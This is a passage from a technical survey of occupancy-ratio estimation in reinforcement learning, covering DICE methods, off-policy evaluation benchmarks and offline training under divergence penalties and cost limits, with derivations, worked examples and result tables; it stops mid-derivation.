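SMODICE minimises this quantity, and DemoDICE adds a penalty for leaving the mixed data. Solving such a problem gives each recorded step a weight. In *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), a method from the same family, the weight is an exponential function of the sum of the log-ratio and terms for later steps. If those terms stay fixed, overestimating the log-ratio by 2 nats multiplies a step's weight by 7.4.

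In one respect, this ratio is easier to learn than the occupancy ratio in a safety constraint. If expert data make up a share $\eta$ of the mixed data, $r$ is a relative ratio of the kind described earlier and can never exceed $1/\eta$. But it also shares the weakness of relative ratios as constraints, which is that they barely separate large ratios. Seo and colleagues use safe demonstrations in place of the expert's and treat the mixed data as a blend of safe behaviour $\mu_S$ and unsafe behaviour $\mu_N$, which gives

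$$\frac{\mu_N}{\mu_S} = \frac{1}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\mu_U}{\mu_S} - \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The ratio of safe to mixed data therefore ranks state-action pairs in the same order as the ratio of safe to unsafe data, and the two give the same decisions once the threshold is adjusted. But their scales differ: with $\eta = 0.1$, pairs that are 90 and 900 times as common in safe behaviour as in unsafe behaviour have safe-to-mixed ratios $\mu_S/\mu_U$ of 9.1 and 9.9.

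Sikchi and colleagues argue that these methods fail when the expert data and the mixed data barely overlap, because the discriminator's errors accumulate during policy training. They tested this by giving each method one labelled expert demonstration and a million steps from a random policy, with either 200 or 30 more expert demonstrations hidden among those steps. Their method, ReCOIL, needs no discriminator. It adds the mixed data to both the trained policy's distribution and the expert's, then matches the two resulting distributions, which are the same only if the policy matches the expert. The table gives normalised returns.

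| Robot | Expert | SMODICE, 200 hidden demonstrations | SMODICE, 30 hidden | ReCOIL, 30 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111 | 102 | 60 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 89 | 80 | 2 | 77 |
| Walker2d | 107 | 106 | 107 | 83 |
| Ant | 131 | 127 | −6 | 67 |

When expert data became scarce, SMODICE's performance collapsed on two robots and dropped on a third. On the fourth, Walker2d, it kept its full performance and beat ReCOIL, so thin overlap doesn't always ruin the ratio estimate. SMODICE failed more clearly on four tasks with a simulated robot hand, where the data mixed human and expert demonstrations. It scored about zero on all four, while plain behavioural cloning on the whole dataset scored between 81 and 123. Sikchi and colleagues attribute this failure to a discriminator that overfits easily in high dimensions.

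These comparisons measure returns, and ReCOIL differs from SMODICE in more than its lack of a discriminator. A smaller experiment, in which the true occupancy was known, supports the diagnosis more directly. In an environment with one starting state and five possible end states, ReCOIL recovered a given policy's occupancy exactly, but the method that relied on coverage did not.

### A safety benchmark

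Most imitation studies report how well a policy performs but not what harm it does. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, measured both on four simulated robot tasks. They collected 40 human demonstrations per task, all with a safety cost of zero. One baseline, GAIL with an off-policy learning algorithm, received only the discriminator's reward. Their own method, SafeQIL, uses the task reward and a discriminator that penalises states that don't resemble the demonstrations. The table gives averages over three training runs.

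| Task | Cost with task reward only | Cost with GAIL | Cost with SafeQIL | Task reward with GAIL | Human task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 49 | 45 | 34 | 7.2 | 11.4 |
| Circling within boundaries | 392 | 34 | 29 | 11.9 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299 | 98 | 70 | 0.1 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245 | 88 | 57 | 0.8 | 7.5 |

GAIL reduced the cost by 91% on the circling task, but on the goal task it was hardly safer than a policy that ignored safety, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. On the button and pushing tasks, its cost was still about a third of the unconstrained policy's, and it earned almost none of the human's reward. SafeQIL's average cost was lower on every task but still far from zero.

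A policy's cost is at most the limit on its true occupancy ratio times the reference policy's cost. If the human policy never incurs a cost, any finite limit would have kept the trained policy's cost at zero, so the GAIL policies must have spent time where the true ratio was infinite. GAIL imposes no such limit, so this result doesn't show that a limit failed. Papadopoulos and Vouros didn't measure the accuracy of the ratios, so the cause could be a discriminator that underestimated them, a reward that flattened them, or a policy that failed to learn from a correct signal. The problem would be harder for a safety penalty, because the policy would also earn a task reward for leaving the reference behaviour.

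## Estimating state ratios for off-policy evaluation

Training a discriminator requires samples from the trained policy, so someone has to run that policy first. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by predicting a policy's return from data that a different policy gathered, which is useful in medicine or robotics, where even a trial run can do harm. The target policy and behaviour policy in this literature correspond to the trained policy and reference policy here. Several well-known methods estimate the occupancy ratio $w$, so before running a policy, a designer could in principle use them to predict how far it will move from the reference. Engineers have also adapted these methods to train policies under a cost limit. The theory behind the estimates is exact, but other methods have predicted returns more accurately on hard tasks.

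### Weighting whole trajectories

The oldest method multiplies action ratios. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state times the probability of every action and every transition. Dividing its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy cancels the starting state and the transitions:

$$W_T = \prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

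If $G$ is the trajectory's return and coverage holds, then $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[W_T\,G] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G]$. The weighted average of recorded returns is therefore an unbiased estimate of $\pi$'s expected return, and the analyst needs no model of the environment to compute it.

Any single estimate can still be badly wrong. Liu and colleagues calculate the variance of the weight for their ring of states, where the reference policy steps clockwise with probability $\rho$ and the trained policy steps counterclockwise with the same probability:

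$$\text{Var}(W_T) = A^{T+1}-1, \qquad A = \frac{\rho^3+(1-\rho)^3}{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

$A$ is the average squared action ratio, and its effect compounds at every step. At $\rho = 0.9$, $A$ is 8.1 and the variance after ten steps is about 1.2 billion. Even at $\rho = 0.6$, where $A$ is only 1.17, the variance reaches 5 million after 100 steps.

This variance usually shows up as an underestimate. At $\rho = 0.9$, a typical ten-step trajectory from the reference policy has nine clockwise steps and a weight of about $1/43{,}000{,}000$. The expected weight is 1, but 93% of it comes from trajectories with at least eight counterclockwise steps, which the reference policy produces about once in 2.7 million attempts. With 10,000 trajectories, the average weight would be a few hundredths at most about nine times out of ten.

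Analysts can lower the variance by weighting each reward only with the action ratios up to its own time step. Dividing by the sum of the weights also lowers the variance, but it introduces some bias and, as Liu and colleagues show, doesn't remove the exponential growth.

### Averaging the products at each state

As noted earlier, a state's ratio is an average of these products over the routes that lead to it. To make this exact for a state and action, pick a time step $t$ at random with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Then

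$$w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[W_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_t = a\right]$$

Multiplying a reference trajectory's probability by $W_t$ gives its probability under the trained policy. Summing these probabilities over the trajectories that pass through $(s,a)$ at time $t$ gives the trained policy's occupancy, and dividing by the reference policy's occupancy gives the ratio.

Replacing a random weight with its average leaves the expected result unchanged and cannot increase the variance. On the ring, the averaged weight is the action ratio of a single step, which has a variance of 7.1 at $\rho=0.9$ regardless of the trajectory's length. Averaging does not reduce the variance for a state that only one route reaches.

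The saving also assumes that somebody knows $w$. Liu and colleagues estimate the state ratio $w(s) = d_\pi(s)/d_{\text{ref}}(s)$ by searching for a function $\hat w$ that satisfies the balance condition, under which the discounted flow into each state must equal the time spent there. They multiply the imbalance at each state by a test function $f$ and average over the data, which gives

$$L(\hat w,f) = \mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(w(s)-\hat w(s)\right)\left(f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s') \mid s]\right)\right]$$

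The correct ratio $w$ makes $L$ zero for every test function $f$, so the method chooses the $\hat w$ that minimizes the largest magnitude of $L$ over the test functions. We can calculate $L$ from recorded transitions without knowing $w$, but we need the reference policy's action probabilities.

The choice of test functions determines which errors the method can detect. If $f$ is the trained policy's value function (its expected discounted return from each state), $L$ is exactly the error in the predicted return. To bound the error of the ratio at every state, Liu and colleagues need a separate test function for each state. This function is the expected discounted number of future visits to that state, divided by $d_{\text{ref}}$ there. If the reference policy spends a millionth of its time in the state, that division multiplies the function by a million. Predicting a return is therefore much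 easier than estimating the ratio accurately in rare states, which a safety constraint requires.

They checked the ratio itself on Taxi, a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with 2,000 states. The estimated occupancies agreed well with the true ones across the states, and the predicted returns were almost as accurate as those from running the trained policy. The reference policy was a mixture of the trained policy and a version from slightly earlier in the same training run, so the two policies were similar.

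### From flow balance to DualDICE

In practice, data often come from several unknown policies, or from people. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed the need for the reference policy's action probabilities. DICE stands for distribution correction estimation. Their derivation starts from the least-squares loss for density ratios:

$$\min_x\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[x(s,a)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[x(s,a)\right]$$

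Its solution is $x = w$, but the second term is an average over the trained policy's visits, and there are no samples of those. The balance condition supplies the missing information. Multiply both sides of it by any bounded function $\nu(s,a)$ and add up over all pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\nu(s',a')\right] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p_0,\,a_0 \sim \pi}\left[\nu(s_0,a_0)\right]$$

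Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the trained policy's action there. On the left, the value of $\nu$ at each time step cancels against the term from the step before, and only the starting value survives. Nachum and colleagues therefore write $x$ as a difference of this kind:

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s',a') \mid s,a\right]$$

This is possible for every bounded $x$ when $\gamma<1$, because $\nu$ is just the value function that the policy would have if $x$ were the reward. Substituting it into the loss gives

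$$\min_\nu\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a') \mid s,a]\right)^2\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s_0,a_0)\right]$$

Both terms now use available data: recorded transitions, starting states, and actions that the trained policy would choose in recorded states.

One obstacle remains. The square contains an average over next states, but the data usually hold only one next state for each pair, and squaring a noisy value gives a result that is too high on average. Since $\tfrac12 y^2 = \max_\zeta\,(y\zeta - \tfrac12\zeta^2)$, a second function $\zeta(s,a)$ can replace the square:

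$$\min_\nu \max_\zeta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\nu(s',a')\right)\zeta(s,a) - \tfrac12\,\zeta(s,a)^2\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s_0,a_0)\right]$$

The next state now enters only linearly, so a single sample causes no bias. For any $\nu$, the best $\zeta$ equals the difference inside the square, so at the solution $\zeta = w$. Training alternates between updating the networks for $\nu$ and $\zeta$, as in adversarial imitation.

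The guarantee assumes coverage and a bounded ratio. Under those conditions, the mean squared error of the predicted return is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ samples, plus one term for what the networks can't represent and another for imperfect optimisation, which is hard to bound for neural networks.

Nachum and colleagues compared DualDICE with an older method that solves the balance condition by step-by-step updates. The two were about equally accurate on Taxi, where matrix algebra solves both problems exactly. With neural networks, DualDICE still gave good estimates for balancing a pole and for Reacher, a task of moving a two-jointed arm, but the older method was too unstable to learn anything on Reacher.

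### A two-state chain

A small example shows what $\nu$ and $\zeta$ look like. An agent starts in state A, where it can choose "stay" or "go". "Go" leads to state B, and from B the environment returns the agent to A half the time, whatever it does. The reference policy chooses "go" with probability 0.1 and the trained policy with probability 0.5. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. If $g$ is the probability of "go" and $b$ the share of time in B, the balance condition is

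$$b = 0.9\left[(1-b)\,g + 0.5\,b\right], \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{0.9\,g}{0.55+0.9\,g}$$

This gives 0.141 for the reference policy and 0.45 for the trained policy, and the ratio for B is exactly 3.2. The other two entries are the state ratio for A, 0.64, multiplied by the action ratios of 0.56 and 5.

| State and action | Reference occupancy | Trained occupancy | Ratio $w$ | Solution $\nu$ |
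|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.773 | 0.275 | 0.36 | 22.1 |
| A, go | 0.086 | 0.275 | 3.2 | 26.2 |
| B | 0.141 | 0.450 | 3.2 | 25.6 |

An agent that goes to B at once has a trajectory weight of 5, and one that first stays in A for a step has a weight of 2.8. The average weight in B over all routes and times is 3.2.

Each ratio is a small difference between large values of $\nu$. For "go", it is $26.24 - 0.9 \times 25.6 = 3.2$, so overestimating the first term by 1% raises the ratio by 8%. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the values of $\nu$ are about nine times larger, and the same 1% error raises the ratio by 78%. This sensitivity probably contributes to the instability that later papers report for DualDICE as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

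The chain also shows what happens when the data lack an important action. Suppose the reference policy chooses "go" once in a million steps. The true ratio for "go" is then about 275,000, and a dataset of 1,000 steps will almost certainly contain no example of it. Without one, the DualDICE loss has no minimum, because raising $\nu$ for "go" makes the second term fall without limit, while $\nu$ for "stay" can adjust to keep the first term constant. The estimate then depends on the network, not the data, as it does in any region that the sample misses.

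### What later versions change

*GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to problems without discounting, where the substitution behind DualDICE fails. It treats the two sides of the balance condition as distributions that both depend on the estimated ratio, and minimises a divergence between them. Without discounting, every multiple of the correct ratio, including zero, also satisfies the condition. The paper rules out the incorrect multiples with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\hat w]-1\right)^2$ and proves that any positive $\lambda$ leads to the correct ratio.

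This method requires $\hat w$ to be non-negative, which can be ensured by, for example, squaring the network's output. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *GradientDICE*, found that squaring can make training stop at the wrong ratios. Their example has one state and two actions, and both policies choose each action half the time, so both true ratios are 1. With the output squared, the gradient is zero at a point where both estimated ratios are 0, so training can stop there. GradientDICE replaces the divergence with a squared error that has the right solution even without the sign restriction. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson prove that GradientDICE converges when the estimated functions are linear in fixed features.

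They also measured errors in the ratio itself, which few papers do. They used a chain with 13 states and two actions, where they could calculate every true ratio. GradientDICE ended with a lower error than GenDICE at four of six discount factors when it stored a separate value for each state-action pair, and at five of six with linear functions. DualDICE was best at $\gamma=0.1$ but became unstable as $\gamma$ rose. However, the conditions were favourable. The data covered all 26 pairs equally, so no true ratio could exceed 26, and they chose the learning rates that gave the lowest error against the true ratios, which a designer who doesn't know those ratios can't do.

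Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, showed that all these methods solve the same linear programme. It maximises the average reward over occupancies that satisfy the balance condition. Only one occupancy does, so the maximum is simply the policy's return. Adding a multiplier $Q(s,a)$ for each balance equation gives the Lagrangian

$$\max_\zeta \min_Q\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0,a_0)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\zeta(s,a)\left(r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)\right]$$

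At the solution, $\zeta$ is the occupancy ratio and $Q$ is the expected discounted return from each state-action pair. The published methods differ in which function they regularise to stabilise training, whether they keep the reward $r$ in the objective, and which extra conditions they impose on the ratio.

| Method | Function regularised | Reward in the objective | Ratio kept non-negative | Ratio made to average 1 |
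|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualDICE | Ratio | No | No | No |
| GenDICE | Multiplier | No | Yes | Yes |
| GradientDICE | Multiplier | No | No | Yes |
| BestDICE | Ratio | Optional | Yes | Yes |

After tests on a grid, the pole and Reacher, Yang and colleagues recommend the combination called BestDICE. Predicting the return from the ratio was consistently more accurate than predicting it from $Q$, and its accuracy hardly changed when they multiplied the rewards by 10 or 100.

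Regularising the ratio causes no bias in their theory, because the balance condition has a single solution and a penalty doesn't change it. This holds for exact functions and full coverage. With few samples, a limited network satisfies the balance condition only approximately, and a penalty on $\zeta^2$ tends to pull the largest ratios down.

### How accurate the estimates proved

The most informative comparison is the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark (DOPE), which Fu, Norouzi and colleagues built from two existing collections of simulated control tasks (*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2021). For each task, they provide a fixed dataset and between 10 and 96 policies, and measured each policy's true return by running it for at least 1,000 episodes. They score a method by its absolute error, the return lost by picking the policy it ranks highest, and rank correlation, which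 is 1 if the method orders the policies correctly and about 0 if it orders them at random.

RL Unplugged is the easier collection. Its data come from agents that were still learning and so tried many things, and the evaluated policies were trained on the same data. Coverage is good and the occupancies are similar. D4RL is harder because it includes human demonstrations, random behaviour and data from single policies, and its evaluated policies were trained separately.

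Fu and colleagues tested two estimators of the occupancy ratio, BestDICE and the variational power method, alongside importance sampling with action ratios. On RL Unplugged, two other methods significantly outperformed all three on every measure. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a network to predict the return from each state-action pair by making successive predictions consistent with each other. The other method learns a simulator of the environment from the data and runs the policy in it.

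Results were much worse on D4RL. Fu and colleagues report an overall rank correlation of 0.25 there, compared with 0.69 on RL Unplugged, though these figures aren't specific to DICE. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest absolute error on D4RL, but importance sampling ranked the policies better. Importance sampling was also among the best methods for a running humanoid with 21 joints, and in mazes with a four-legged robot it was the only method whose rank correlation stayed above zero. No method was close to perfect on any measure in either collection.

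Fu and colleagues found the weak results for DICE somewhat surprising. They suspect that one cause is the relationship between the policy that collected the data and the one being evaluated, since in their experience every method works better when the data come from a noisy version of the evaluated policy. Earlier successful tests often used such data. In the Reacher test of GradientDICE, both policies were the same controller with different amounts of random noise. Fu and colleagues also note that the other methods may benefit from years of engineering in policy training.

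A policy held close to its reference resembles the favourable case, in which coverage is good and occupancies are similar. But DICE also did worse than other methods on RL Unplugged, which was designed to have both properties.

One criticism of DOPE is that Fu and colleagues estimated the reference policy's action probabilities from the data when they tested importance sampling. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and attributes its more accurate importance-sampling results to this. The criticism doesn't apply to DOPE's results for DICE, because DICE never uses those probabilities.

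An earlier comparison, *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin and colleagues, 2019), stress-tested the methods under widely varied conditions and produced guidelines for choosing among them. Its tasks range from small tabular problems to Atari games played from images. Fu and colleagues point out that it uses only discrete actions, measures only squared error and assumes the data provide full coverage. It therefore doesn't test how an estimator behaves when the trained policy goes outside the data, a case a safety constraint must handle.

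Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*, judged that existing ratio estimators relied on complex optimisation tricks and succeeded mostly on toy problems. Their method replaces the saddle point with the successor representation, which predicts the discounted future visits that follow each state-action pair. Averaged over starting states, these predictions describe the trained policy's occupancy, which the least-squares loss lacked. Standard deep reinforcement learning can train the representation without the reward, and Fujimoto and colleagues found the resulting algorithm stable enough for Atari games and simulated robots. However, one can also predict the return directly from the successor representation, so computing the ratio is useful mainly when the ratio itself is the goal, as it is for a constraint.

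All these benchmarks measure how accurately estimators predict returns, but an estimator can predict the correct return with incorrect ratios. Suppose an estimator for the two-state chain gives a ratio of 0.64 for both actions in A and 3.2 for B. It predicts the exact return for every reward that depends only on the state, but it understates the ratio for "go", the action that leads away from familiar states, by a factor of five. With plenty of data, though, an estimator whose weighted rewards give the wrong return must have the wrong ratio somewhere.

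### Confidence intervals from CoinDICE

*CoinDICE* (2020) uses generalised empirical likelihood to put a confidence interval around the predicted return. Normally each of the $n$ recorded transitions has weight $1/n$. The technique solves the evaluation problem for every set of weights $p_i$ that stays close to these equal weights, and the lowest and highest returns it finds are the ends of the interval.

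The simplest case is the average of $n$ independent numbers. If the weights $p_i$ satisfy $\sum_i (np_i-1)^2 \le 3.84$, the lowest and highest weighted averages are 1.96 standard errors below and above the ordinary average. These are the ends of the textbook 95% interval. CoinDICE applies the same idea to the linear programme for policy evaluation, with the multiplier restricted to combinations of chosen features. The paper analyses how often the interval contains the true return as the sample grows, and gives a bound for finite samples. In its experiments, CoinDICE did better than several strong baselines.

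The basic technique assumes independent samples, but steps from the same episode are dependent. The chosen features must also be rich enough to express the solution, or the interval may be centred on the wrong value. Coverage matters most for safety, because reweighting only changes how much each recorded transition counts and can't add transitions that never occurred. If the 1,000 recorded steps in the two-state chain contain no "go", the analyst can't learn anything about B by reweighting them.

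The interval applies to a return, not to the ratio at each point, but a designer can choose a reward that gives the average ratio over a region. If the reward is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the return equals the share of time the trained policy spends there, which is 0.45 for B. Dividing this share and its interval by the reference policy's share gives the region's average ratio, with an uncertainty range, before the trained policy has run.

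### Methods since 2025

Some of the newest methods predict returns by generating trajectories. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) joins short pieces of behaviour generated by a diffusion model. It evaluates ten policies for each D4RL task and includes a density-ratio estimator among its baselines. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) trains a model to predict the next state and reward, then runs policies inside it. Its baselines include DICE and the variational power method, both from DOPE. Both papers score predicted returns and policy rankings, so they don't test whether ratio estimates have become more accurate.

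Recent work on value functions includes *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026), which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. In a toy problem with extremely heavy-tailed rewards, its estimates of the mean stayed within 0.2 of zero in all 400 trials, while those from a network trained on squared error often fell outside that range. A designer can use such methods to predict that a policy will earn a poor return or incur a high cost, but only if someone has specified that cost.

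## Offline training under divergence penalties and cost limits

Off-policy evaluation uses a fixed dataset to judge an existing policy, while offline training also uses the dataset to choose the policy. The learner can't try anything out until training ends, so it gets no new samples to correct a ratio that is too low. Engineers mostly rely on two safeguards: a divergence penalty, which keeps the policy close to the data, and a cost limit, which caps the policy's predicted harm. Training with a divergence penalty has produced good policies even with ratios of doubtful accuracy, but a cost limit needs ratios of the right size. One popular way of training the ratios gets their size wrong even with unlimited data.

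### Penalties when the data-collecting policy is unknown

In offline training, the dataset serves as the reference policy. Let $\mu_D(s,a)$ be the fraction of records in the dataset with state $s$ and action $a$, and let $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ be the fraction of records at state $s$ that have action $a$. The data often come from several programs or people, so designers can't look up $\pi_D$ and have to estimate even the action ratio $\pi/\pi_D$.

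Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of doing this. One is to fit a model $\hat\pi_D$ to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood and insert it into the KL divergence:

$$\hat D(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \hat\pi_D(a \mid s)\right]$$

The other method doesn't use the fitted model $\hat\pi_D$. It trains a discriminator network to estimate the ratio by maximising the variational KL bound from the two-Gaussian problem. The discriminator needs retraining as the policy changes, whereas $\hat\pi_D$ needs fitting only once. Both methods compare actions only in recorded states, so neither limits which states the policy later visits.

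Wu and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated robots. For each robot, they used a partly trained policy with varying amounts of random noise to generate five datasets of a million steps each. They tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength for each method. At the best settings, penalties based on either KL estimate or on two other measures of distance led to similar returns, well above those of the partly trained policy. The discriminator version was more sensitive to its settings, possibly because its training is more complicated.

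Similar returns don't imply similarly accurate ratios, because a search over penalty strengths can compensate for an error in their scale. The search also relied on returns measured in the simulator, which a designer working offline wouldn't have. Wu and colleagues tested whether the value predictions learned during training could guide the search instead, but found them a poor indicator of performance.

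The two estimates can fail in different places. Suppose recorded drivers avoid an obstacle by steering left or right equally often, with actions clustered around −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each cluster. A single Gaussian fitted to these actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density is highest at 0, the action that hits the obstacle. It assigns that action a log-density of −0.9, when the true value is about −48.6. The penalty therefore underestimates the log-ratio for driving straight on by about 48 nats. A more flexible density model, or a discriminator that can represent the gap between the clusters, would avoid this error. However, Wu and colleagues regularised their discriminator with a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in its output and so tends to flatten large ratios.

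They also found that an earlier method, BEAR, did not enforce its hard limit on distance as intended. BEAR sets a threshold for the average distance between the policy's actions and those of the fitted model, and raises the weight of its penalty while the distance exceeds the threshold. At the recommended threshold, the weight kept rising during training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the limit. BEAR still produced good policies, so returns alone would not have shown that the limit was failing. Replacing the adjustable weight with a fixed one improved the policies slightly.

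### Predicting cost with the policy's own ratios

If designers can recognise harm in the records, they can attach a cost $C(s,a)$ to each step and require the policy's average cost to stay below a limit $\hat c$. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, search directly for the occupancy $\mu$ that earns the most reward within this limit:

$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_D}\left[f(w)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[C] \le \hat c, \qquad w = \frac{\mu}{\mu_D}$$

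The convex function $f$ penalises distance from the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The occupancy must also satisfy the balance condition, since otherwise no policy could produce it.

To solve this, they attach a multiplier $\nu(s)$ to the balance equation of each state and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the cost limit. Collecting the terms for each pair gives $w\,e - \alpha f(w)$, where

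$$e(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,C(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s)$$

The multiplier $\nu$ behaves like a value function, so $e$ is the pair's advantage over what the state normally offers, after a charge for cost. The expression is largest where $f'(w) = e/\alpha$. For a chi-squared penalty, $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$, this gives

$$w(s,a) = \max\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

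A state-action pair with zero advantage gets a ratio of 1, a pair with an advantage of $5\alpha$ gets a ratio of 6, and any pair with an advantage below $-\alpha$ gets a ratio of 0. Behavioural cloning weighted by these ratios then produces the policy.

The same ratios also predict the policy's cost, as $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_D}[w\,C]$. Training raises $\lambda$ while this prediction exceeds $\hat c$ and lowers it otherwise. Using one set of ratios both to determine the policy and to check its cost is convenient, but an error in the ratios then affects both. The prediction also assumes that cloning reproduces the calculated occupancy exactly.

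Lee and colleagues explain why checking a policy against the cost limit requires more accurate estimates than searching for a policy with high reward. Errors in predicted reward may do little harm as long as better actions still rank above worse ones, but whether a policy meets the limit depends on the absolute size of its cost. If the estimated ratios at costly state-action pairs are half their true values, a policy with twice the permitted cost passes the check.

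Unbiased cost predictions do not ensure that the policy meets the cost limit. When the limit restricts the policy, training ends with the predicted cost at the limit $\hat c$. If the prediction errors are symmetric, the true cost then exceeds the limit about half the time, and probably more often, because the search tends to select policies whose cost is underestimated.

A cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from each state-action pair, is subject to the same selection. Wu and colleagues describe the common view that critics are more likely to overestimate the value of unseen pairs, which leads a policy that maximises reward towards those pairs. A policy that minimises cost favours pairs with low predicted cost, so it tends to choose those whose cost the critic underestimates. Lee and colleagues added a cost critic and an adjustable penalty to a leading offline method, but the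 resulting policy still violated the cost limit on a simulated walking robot.

### A bound on the predicted cost

Lee and colleagues therefore apply the limit to an upper bound on the cost instead of the prediction itself. They look for the reweighting $\tilde p$ of the dataset that makes the predicted cost as high as possible while staying close to the original data:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[w\,C\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p \parallel \mu_D) \le \varepsilon$$

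The reweighted data must also satisfy the balance condition. The idea comes from CoinDICE, which estimates a new ratio for each reweighting. COptiDICE reuses the existing ratio, which removes a nested optimisation and reduces computation enough to recompute the bound throughout training.

The safety margin is modest in a simplified example with no balance condition, every ratio set to 1, and a cost of 1 on a tenth of the recorded steps and 0 on the rest. The predicted cost is then 0.1. In their smaller experiments, Lee and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.1/N$ for $N$ trajectories, which gives an upper bound of 0.145 with 10 trajectories and 0.104 with 1,000. If costs within each trajectory are perfectly correlated, the bound is about 0.45 standard errors above the prediction, which gives a one-sided confidence of about 67%.

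The bound covers sampling error in the average much better than errors in the ratio. Suppose 1% of the steps in the dataset have a cost of 1 and the rest cost 0. The trained policy visits the costly steps ten times as often, but the estimated ratio there is 1. The true cost is 0.1, the prediction is 0.01 and, with 1,000 trajectories, the bound is about 0.011. The reweighting treats the ratio of 1 as correct and adds only a small margin in case the dataset contains too few costly steps by chance.

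Another source of error also makes the bound slightly too low. The bound's final form contains the logarithm of an average, which Lee and colleagues approximate on batches of 1,024 records. Because the logarithm is concave, the mean of the batch logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the overall average. They acknowledge this bias and report that the approximation worked well in practice.

The experiments still show a clear benefit from the bound. Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 random environments with 50 states and a cost limit of 0.1, and collected between 10 and 2,000 trajectories in each. When the data-collecting policy had a cost of 0.09, the version without the bound violated the limit less than a planner that relied on a model fitted to the data, but it still needed an extra safeguard. When the data-collecting policy had a cost of 0.11, every method except the bounded version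 violated the limit severely. In that case the divergence penalty makes the limit harder to meet, because it pulls the policy towards data that exceed the limit.

The pattern was the same on four simulated control tasks, where the version without the bound frequently broke the limit and the bounded version was more robust. A larger $\varepsilon$ made the policy more cautious. The results are average costs, not the share of runs that broke the limit, so an average just below 0.1 could still include many violations.

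In *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022) first find the policy with the highest reward and then move to the nearest occupancy that meets the cost limit. They prove that, for finite samples, the true cost exceeds a bound calculated from the data by at most a small correction, with high probability. The correction shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the occupancy ratio has a finite upper limit and meets a technical smoothness condition. As with the discriminator theorem, a designer can't confirm that upper limit from samples. One of their tests uses a 5-by-5 grid and data from a policy that chooses actions at random, which easily meets the assumption because it visits every square often.

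### When the ratios ignore the states

COptiDICE belongs to a family of methods that performed poorly on large problems until engineers changed how they train $\nu$. The original loss contains both $\nu(s)$ and $\nu(s')$, whose gradients can conflict. Newer methods use a semi-gradient, which means they treat $\nu(s')$ as a fixed target, as most deep reinforcement learning does, and update only $\nu(s)$. They also replace the starting states in the loss with states from the whole dataset.

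Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that these changes solve a different problem. In their simplified version, SemiDICE, a separate network $Q(s,a)$ predicts the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Let $y(s,a)$ be the advantage $Q(s,a)-\nu(s)$ divided by $\alpha$. The multiplier $\nu$ then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_D}\big[\nu(s) + \alpha\,h(y(s,a))\big], \qquad h(y) = \max_{x \ge 0}\,\big(xy - f(x)\big)$$

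The derivative of $h$ is the weight $w(s,a)$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $\nu(s)$ to zero therefore gives, for every state,

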